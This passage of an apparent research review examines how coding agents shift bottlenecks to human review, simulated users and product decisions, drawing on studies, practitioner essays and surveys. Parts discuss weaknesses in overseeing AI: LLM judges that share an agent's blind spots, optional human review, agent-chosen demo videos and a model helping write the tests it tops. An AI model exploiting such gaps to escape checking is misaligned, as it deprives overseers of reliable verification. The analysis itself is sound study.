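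AI assistance can also give a reviewer more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which some code reviewers saw AI-written fixes based on their own comments. They spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Collapsing the fixes by default removed the slowdown. The trial did not measure accuracy, so the reviewers might have caught more mistakes in the extra time.

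AI can sometimes check things people would otherwise skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had opened the code behind a paper. One said a human reviewer would not have done so and would have missed a reported problem that would make the paper's core data wrong. Another said an AI's criticism seemed right, but they could not be certain without reading all the code. People's time therefore still limits how many of the AI's findings they can confirm.

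People may also fail to spend more time reviewing harder work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants estimated how long a task would take them alone, then reviewed an agent's attempt at it. Their estimates had almost no relationship to how long they spent reviewing. They may have checked difficult work too quickly, or they may have been bad at estimating.

None of these studies isolates the effect of time. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, while Zheng and colleagues let people take as long as they wanted. *HANSEL* (2026), which tested two interfaces for checking web agents' work, gave everyone five minutes per task. Isolating the effect of time would require giving some reviewers two minutes and others ten for the same work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for controlled studies of the related problems of fatigue and automation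 bias (the tendency to trust a program's output too readily) in code review.

### Simulated users compared with people

If people have too little time to answer questions or judge work, a language model could do both. The simulated users in these experiments already fill the customer's role, and researchers can check their answers against those of real people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models varied less than the people, volunteered more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. The models examined also often rated the service higher than people did.

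A simulated customer who always answers clearly is too cooperative to test an agent well. A real customer may forget to mention an order number, misunderstand the question or give up. An agent that relies on clear answers would do well with the simulated customer but struggle with a real one.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured how well simulated users predicted an agent's success with people. With GPT-4o as the agent in a set of online-shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

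The comparison with people used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, defined by how many of the agent's five attempts with a simulated user had succeeded, from none to all. By design, the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, but the two averages were close because differences at individual levels partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The average gap across the levels was 15.1 percentage points.

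Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that an agent completes one time in five has about a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. It would then count as impossible with a simulated user, but new attempts would tend to go better even with the same simulated user. Rerunning the simulated conversations on the chosen tasks would have given a useful baseline for the results with people.

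This problem affects the comparison between groups of people less, because they all did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results differed from human results by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tested its agent only on simulated users could miss that it served some customers much worse than others.

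The instructions given to a simulated user can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that reviews an agent's questions before the agent asks them. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the method raised the score by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for. When the simulated users followed the benchmark's original instructions, the method lowered the score by 2.5 points. Nobody knows which kind of simulated user is more realistic.

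Researchers are trying to make simulated users more lifelike. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds them from recorded sessions with coding agents, using each person's aims and conditions for accepting the work. This should reproduce some of the ways real users are vague or demanding. But a recording contains only what the person said about the work they saw, so the simulated user's reactions to different work are guesses.

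Even the people in the two comparisons were acting out assigned tasks, such as returning an order, so the comparisons covered how they communicated but not what they wanted. A simulated patient could match real patients perfectly in such a test and still be no help in explaining why some of them avoid booking online.

### Errors shared by the agent and its judge

Human proxies often get things wrong because they lack authority, know the work only second-hand, have their own interests or rely on old experience. A language model acting as a proxy can have most of these problems too. Its cooperative manner can also lead it to give a fluent guess immediately when it doesn't know the answer, whereas a human proxy might hesitate or promise to find out.

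Asking several simulated users may not reveal that their answers are guesses. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, an agent asked which year its user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. Four real people could also agree on a wrong answer, but they would each draw on different experience. If one model plays all four users, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

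The same problem arises when one model judges another's work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of increments. If its judge misses 20% of these mistakes, 2% of increments contain a mistake that gets through. If the judge was trained on similar data and shares many of the agent's assumptions, it might miss 80%, which raises the figure to 8% of increments. A judge's general accuracy can therefore be misleading, because a judge that is excellent at finding other people's mistakes could still be poor at finding this agent's.

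If the clinic's agent and a second program are both built on the assumption that every patient has a mobile phone, the second program won't catch that mistake in the booking form, however often it runs. A receptionist who had spent the morning on the phone with patients in their eighties would be more likely to notice it.

Keeping the judge independent is hard even in research. In *SWE-Clar*, GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the real conversations and helped write the acceptance tests, then got the highest score of the nine models. If Astra misread what a client wanted, the tests could contain and reward the same misreading. Two human reviewers checked the tasks for consistency, and Astra may simply be the best model, but the score alone can't show whether the tests favored it. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, checked the client's replies and graded the quiz answers, yet tied for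 second-lowest when it took the test itself, so using the same model to run and take the test does not guarantee a high score.

*More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how well AI code reviewers handled plausible but wrong changes. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the reviewers tested, also helped to classify the reviews in part of the study and settled disagreements with a second model from the same company. No person checked those classifications. The researchers disclosed this and checked the 90 code changes themselves, 30 each.

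Some of the scientists who assessed AI reviews of Nature papers took a similar shortcut by asking Claude Code whether an AI's claim about a paper's code was true.

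## Surveys and practitioners' accounts of deciding what to build

In most of the experiments, the simulated user already had a list of what the software should do. On a real project, someone has to work out what belongs on the list, and some people who run software teams now consider that the slowest part of the job.

Andrew Ng is the best-known practitioner to describe the problem. He founded Google Brain and leads AI Fund, a studio that starts companies. Ng calls the problem the "Product Management Bottleneck". A product manager decides what a team should build, so the job overlaps heavily with the product owner's.

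### A week's wait for feedback

In No Priors' *How Agentic AI is Transforming The Startup Landscape with Andrew Ng* (2025), a podcast episode, Ng argued that a week's wait for user feedback matters little when a prototype takes three weeks to build, but a great deal when it takes a day. In working days, the example looks like this:

| | Building | Waiting for feedback | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
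| Before coding agents | 15 days | 5 days | 20 days |
| With coding agents | 1 day | 5 days | 6 days |

Building is 15 times faster, but the whole round is only 3.3 times faster. Even if building took no time, a round would last five days. Halving the wait would now save two and a half days, compared with half a day from halving the building time.

Users in this example answer as quickly as before, and the team still finishes sooner. So the bottleneck limits further gains without necessarily making anyone worse off. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026) makes a stronger claim: "Each step gets faster while the work as a whole does not." It suggests that this is partly because agents are joining processes designed for people, but this is a hypothesis rather than a measured result.

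The bottleneck may also not be new. DX (2026), a company that studies developer productivity, cites Microsoft research in which engineers spent about 14% of their time writing code. If agents wrote that code instantly and changed nothing else, engineers would finish their work 1.16 times as fast. Agents also test, document and repair code, so the real gain can be larger. Still, XP customers were already overloaded when people wrote all the code, and faster building has probably made an old shortage of their time more obvious.

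### Quick feedback and accurate feedback

Ng's earlier letter *How to Get User Feedback to Your AI Products* lists ways to shorten the wait, with rough guesses at how long each takes:

| Source of feedback | Time |
|---|---|
| 3 friends or team members | Half a day |
| 10 friends or team members | 2 days |
| 100 volunteer testers | About a week |
| 1,000 users | About 2 weeks |
| Users of an existing product that includes the new feature | 1 to 2 months |

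Ng expects the slower methods to be more accurate, but advises teams to learn what they can from the quick ones first. Asking three colleagues gets feedback sooner, but it is less accurate because they are proxies for the users. That is a good trade for some questions. Three friends of the clinic manager could find a confusing button in an afternoon, but they probably all have mobile phones, so they might miss a problem that affects patients without one.

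A later letter, *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, recommends an even faster approach, in which product managers decide "by gut". Ng values those who understand users well enough to do this and who use every interview, survey and test to improve their intuition for the next decision.

The letter's own example fits this advice a little awkwardly. Ng's team could not agree which of four features users would prefer, so it surveyed about 1,000 users, and the result contradicted Ng's initial belief. Ng still thought that simply building what the survey favoured would be a worse approach. Surveys can be flawed, and they slow decisions down. Ng would instead work out why the result was surprising, revise the mental model of users, and base the decision on the revised model.

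That is reasonable if the revised model predicts users better. We can't tell from the anecdote whether it does, because Ng doesn't report how the decision turned out. The anecdote does show that someone with long experience and confident instincts can be wrong about what users want, and that the team found out only because it asked them. A product manager can answer many more questions a day by intuition than by asking users. To know how well those answers match what users want, the team would have to keep surveying users about some of them, including the ones that seem obvious.

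Ng limits the advice to products that depend on a few important decisions. Nobody could personally choose every advertisement on a large website, so choosing them requires automated experiments.

### Engineers per product manager

Another response is to hire more product managers. In *AI Product Managers Will Be In-Demand*, Ng argues that as software gets cheaper to build, companies should want more people who can decide what to build, just as people bought more petrol when cars got cheaper. The letter gives six engineers per product manager as a common ratio and four to ten as the typical range.

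*AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists* reports that some teams are moving from about eight engineers per product manager to as few as one. Breunig (2025), in *Bottleneck or Bisect*, quotes a talk in which Ng described a team that had proposed half an engineer per product manager, instead of four. Ng added, "I still don't know if this proposal is a good idea".

A simple calculation shows how large these changes are. If each feature needs the same amount of a product manager's time, then:

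product manager's load = engineers per product manager × output per engineer

If engineers double their output, a team with six engineers per product manager has to move to three to keep the product manager's load constant. By the same reasoning, going from eight engineers to one makes sense if each engineer produces eight times as much. The team that wanted half an engineer instead of four would need the same increase. At the company studied by He and colleagues, output per developer roughly doubled. Ng writes about coding that is 10 or 100 times faster, which may be true of prototypes. Ratios of one engineer or fewer per product manager are unsuitable for a company that maintains a large existing product.

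All of this is Ng's own account of teams he runs or watches, mostly small ones working on new products. He doesn't say how many teams there were or compare their results before and after the change. A team's request for more product managers shows only that it felt short of decisions, since it hadn't yet tried the new ratio.

In the letters, Ng warns that product managers may not be the last bottleneck. Some of his teams built features faster than the marketing department could work out how to explain them, and software built in a day could need a week of legal review. Adding product managers does not give lawyers more time for those reviews. XP customers spent much of their week getting agreement from departments like marketing and legal.

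### Product owners who use AI

*Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (Steghöfer, 2026) covers eight product owners at XITASO, a German company with 240 employees that builds software for other firms. Steghöfer interviewed five of them in December 2025 and January 2026 and the other three in April.

AI tools sped up much of the product owners' own work. One reported turning a spreadsheet into a product backlog in two hours instead of eight. Another said assessing a public tender, an invitation to bid for a contract, took 30 minutes instead of four hours.

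The rest of the project did not speed up to match. One product owner said the team needed as many rounds of discussion about its backlog as before. Another observed that "the feedback cycle with the customer cannot be accelerated at will". Steghöfer concludes that a product owner who works faster than the customer can respond may commit the team to the wrong requirements sooner. This is the same problem as work at risk, but it starts in the backlog, before anyone builds anything.

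The tools also replaced some conversations within the team. One product owner connected Claude Code to both the backlog and the source code, and could then ask it whether a feature was feasible without waiting for a meeting with developers. This saved everyone time, but the developers no longer helped to shape the requirement and received a finished description without the discussion behind it. In another case, a product owner uploaded an AI-written story without checking it, and a developer reacted badly to its highly technical text.

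An AI tool can write a story card so long and tidy that the conversation XP relied on seems unnecessary. One generated story wrongly assumed that users had to register every time they logged in. The product owner caught that mistake, but a less obvious one could easily reach developers who weren't in the discussion and had no reason to question it.

Steghöfer is XITASO's head of research and innovation, so colleagues may have held back criticism, and no second person independently coded the interviews. Steghöfer chose eight of the company's 17 product owners, all experienced and actively using AI. Some of the others couldn't use AI because their customers forbade it, so the study may understate how much customers restrict AI use across the company.

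The two rounds involved different people, so it is hard to tell change over time from differences between individuals. For example, the connection to the source code appeared only in the second round, and only one person had it. The evidence that private dialogue displaces discussion comes mainly from two of the eight participants.

The paper also names two binding constraints. One is the poor connections between tools, and the other is the people around them. Both can be right, since a tool that cannot read the backlog limits what a product owner gets done in a morning, while a customer who takes a week to reply limits the project. We can't compare the two because nobody recorded how many days any project spent waiting for either.

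### When people become the constraint

Developers have been arguing publicly about similar delays in code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, and used language models to label a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. The researchers used those labels to build a theory of how agents affect review, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

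Much of the theory concerns why people skim the code they review. They skim because their workload is growing and because polished code looks correct. Reviewers who skim also learn less about the code, so they are less prepared to review the next change. The researchers present these as propositions to test. The documents show what people argue about in public, and vocal early adopters and companies selling review tools write much of this kind of material.

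One of the propositions also matters for acceptance. A reviewer can ask a person what their code was meant to do, but with an agent's code there may be nobody who formed that intention in detail, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it from the code. If the clinic manager never decided whether patients may cancel on the day of an appointment, reading the code carefully won't reveal whether the agent's cancellation rule is right.

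One practitioner complained, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." This is a fair worry for someone responsible for the code, but trying the product is the customer's job. A team that moves people from reading code to trying the product could end up with better acceptance and worse code review.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that made roughly this move. Three engineers, later seven, built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Agents wrote about a million lines. As output grew, Lopopolo writes, "our bottleneck became human QA capacity", meaning people's capacity to check the product's quality.

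The team responded by letting agents do more of the checking. Each agent could start its own copy of the application, click through it, take screenshots and read its logs. Agents also took over almost all code review, and human review became optional. The engineers were left with most of what an on-site customer does, apart from answering questions. They set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and confirmed that the results were right.

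The team merged changes with few compulsory checks, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This approach depends on someone noticing what needs correcting. The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI, some of whom used it daily, and they could tell the team when it broke or annoyed them, but the clinic's patients have no such way to report problems.

A second OpenAI account, *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), reports that most engineers could comfortably direct three to five agent sessions. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what. The team then built Symphony, which assigns an agent to every open item on a task board, and people review the results. Some teams merged six times as many pull requests within three weeks.

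In return, people could no longer steer an agent as it worked, and its output sometimes missed the goal completely. The team used these failures to improve its instructions and tests. For problems that were ambiguous or needed good judgement, engineers worked with an agent directly instead of using Symphony.

With Symphony, the team's product manager can request a feature without touching the code and get back a package that includes a video of it working in the product. This makes acceptance much quicker, but the agent chooses what to film. A video of a successful booking would not show the clinic manager what happens when a patient leaves the phone number blank, so the manager would still need to try the page.

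Both accounts come from OpenAI, which sells the agent, and neither covers how often users wanted what the team built. They are more convincing about the constraint than about the solution, because the company had little to gain by reporting that its engineers couldn't keep up.

### Surveys of developers

Refactoring (2026), a newsletter on software development, surveyed 340 engineering professionals, with funding from the software vendor Atono. When they read a description of a task, 27% said that both the problem and the criteria for success were clear. Another 35% said that only the problem was clear, and 13% only the criteria. In total, the problem was clear to 62% of respondents and the criteria to 40%.

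In the survey, 35% of respondents said unclear or changing specifications most often slowed the whole team down, about twice as many as chose testing. The survey has no comparable figures from before coding agents, so it can't show that agents caused this. Engineers have complained about vague requirements for decades, and nobody asked the product owners for their view.

In the same survey, sixty per cent of respondents often or almost always needed to ask questions before starting a task. Refactoring treats this as a planning failure, but a healthy XP team would have given the same answer, because XP relies on such questions. It would be more useful to ask respondents how long they waited for the reply and whether it turned out to be right.

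Madrona's *On to the Next Bottleneck* (2026) asked 49 product and engineering leaders where bottlenecks had moved. The queue for code review was named by 57% and unclear specifications by 49%, a difference of about four people. Madrona is an investor and surveyed the leaders ahead of its own conference, and 63% of them measured AI's effect on productivity mainly by anecdote and sentiment. Their answers are good evidence that leaders notice both problems, but not of which one is more serious.

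In a much broader survey, Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI had a more positive influence on team performance where teams focused on their users. This fits Ng's argument, though well-run teams may simply be better at both using AI and focusing on users.

### Whether the limit is temporary

The shortage of decisions might ease as teams adjust to agents. Product owners may catch up once they have good AI tools of their own. *AI-Native Product Management* (2026) proposes that AI should take part in product work continuously, not only when prompted. Only 9% of the teams in Refactoring's survey used AI to help with requirements, so there is plenty of room for growth.

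The tools can also help get judgements from users. Product owners at XITASO built clickable prototypes during meetings with customers, who could react to a screen instead of a list of stories. One used an AI interviewer to question many stakeholders at once, although less technical people were hesitant to talk to it.

So far, saving time with AI has not clearly reduced product managers' work. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 885 product managers at Microsoft, conducted between April and June 2025. Among those who did not manage other people, 81% agreed that AI often saved them time, but 56% said their work took no less effort. They used it mostly for documents, with 73% drafting or refining them and 22% using it for user research or data analysis. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the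 percentages are probably out of date.

Many of these product managers felt personally answerable for the result and were reluctant to hand over work such as specifications to AI. One wrote that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". This reason for using AI selectively may last longer than others, because a better tool would not change who has to explain a bad decision to the customer.

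The effect of AI tools depends on how product owners spend the hours they save. Suppose a product owner spends 20 hours a week writing and 10 with users, and AI halves the writing time. Spending the ten saved hours with users would double contact, while spending them on writing more stories would give the same users twice as much to judge. To support the optimistic view, a study would have to follow product owners before and after they got the tools, and show that users gave their verdicts sooner and were at least as satisfied a month later.

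Engineers could also make more of the decisions themselves. Ng argues that even with one product manager per engineer, communication between the two slows them down, and that the fastest teams have engineers who understand users and decide what to build. In Refactoring's survey, 59% of respondents handled more of the product process than a year earlier. People interviewed for *The impact of artificial intelligence on enterprise software user roles* (2026) expected roles to become less distinct.

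If each engineer on a team of six engineers and one product manager spends one day a week learning what users need, the team's time for product work rises from five days a week to eleven. Building time falls by only a fifth, which agents could easily make up.

But the users have no more time than before, and six engineers may all want to interview the same two receptionists. An engineer who also accepts the feature is checking their own guess. Breunig expects companies to rely more on engineers working directly with customers, but warns that an engineer who builds for a single client has no time for the bigger picture. The programmer at SwiftCorp who took over the customer's job found it much harder than expected. Supporters would have to show that engineers' decisions match users' wishes about as often as a good product manager's do, particularly when users disagree.

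Finally, a team could release the work and watch what people do with it. Real behaviour can be better evidence than an opinion given in a meeting, and collecting it takes little of anyone's time. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), Auchenberg described how teams at Stripe set up a way to show real users something, get their reactions and ship an improvement before committing to major design decisions. They aimed to do all this in less than a day, which would be harder for companies without Stripe's supply of willing users.

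Usage data can also be slow to collect. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether a new page raises the share of patients who complete a booking from 60% to 65%. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 1,470 patients on each version. With 50 visitors a day, the test takes about two months, much longer than asking the receptionists. A site with 50,000 visitors a day would finish the same test in an hour and a half. Usage data can therefore relieve the bottleneck much sooner for large products than for small ones.

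Even a large product's usage data can miss what matters to people. Breunig cites OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in 2025, which upset users who had become attached to the tone of an older model, GPT-4o. Breunig argues that the company could have sorted every conversation by purpose and still not have learned that some people thought of the model as a friend. Usage data could replace users' opinions only if it predicted what people say about a product after using it for some time, and if it included those who tried it once and left.

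Someone also has to decide what to measure. Every's *Drowning in Demos* describes a company where anyone could build a prototype in a day, but nobody knew which ones had worked. The team then spent six weeks defining success with people from several departments before building anything.
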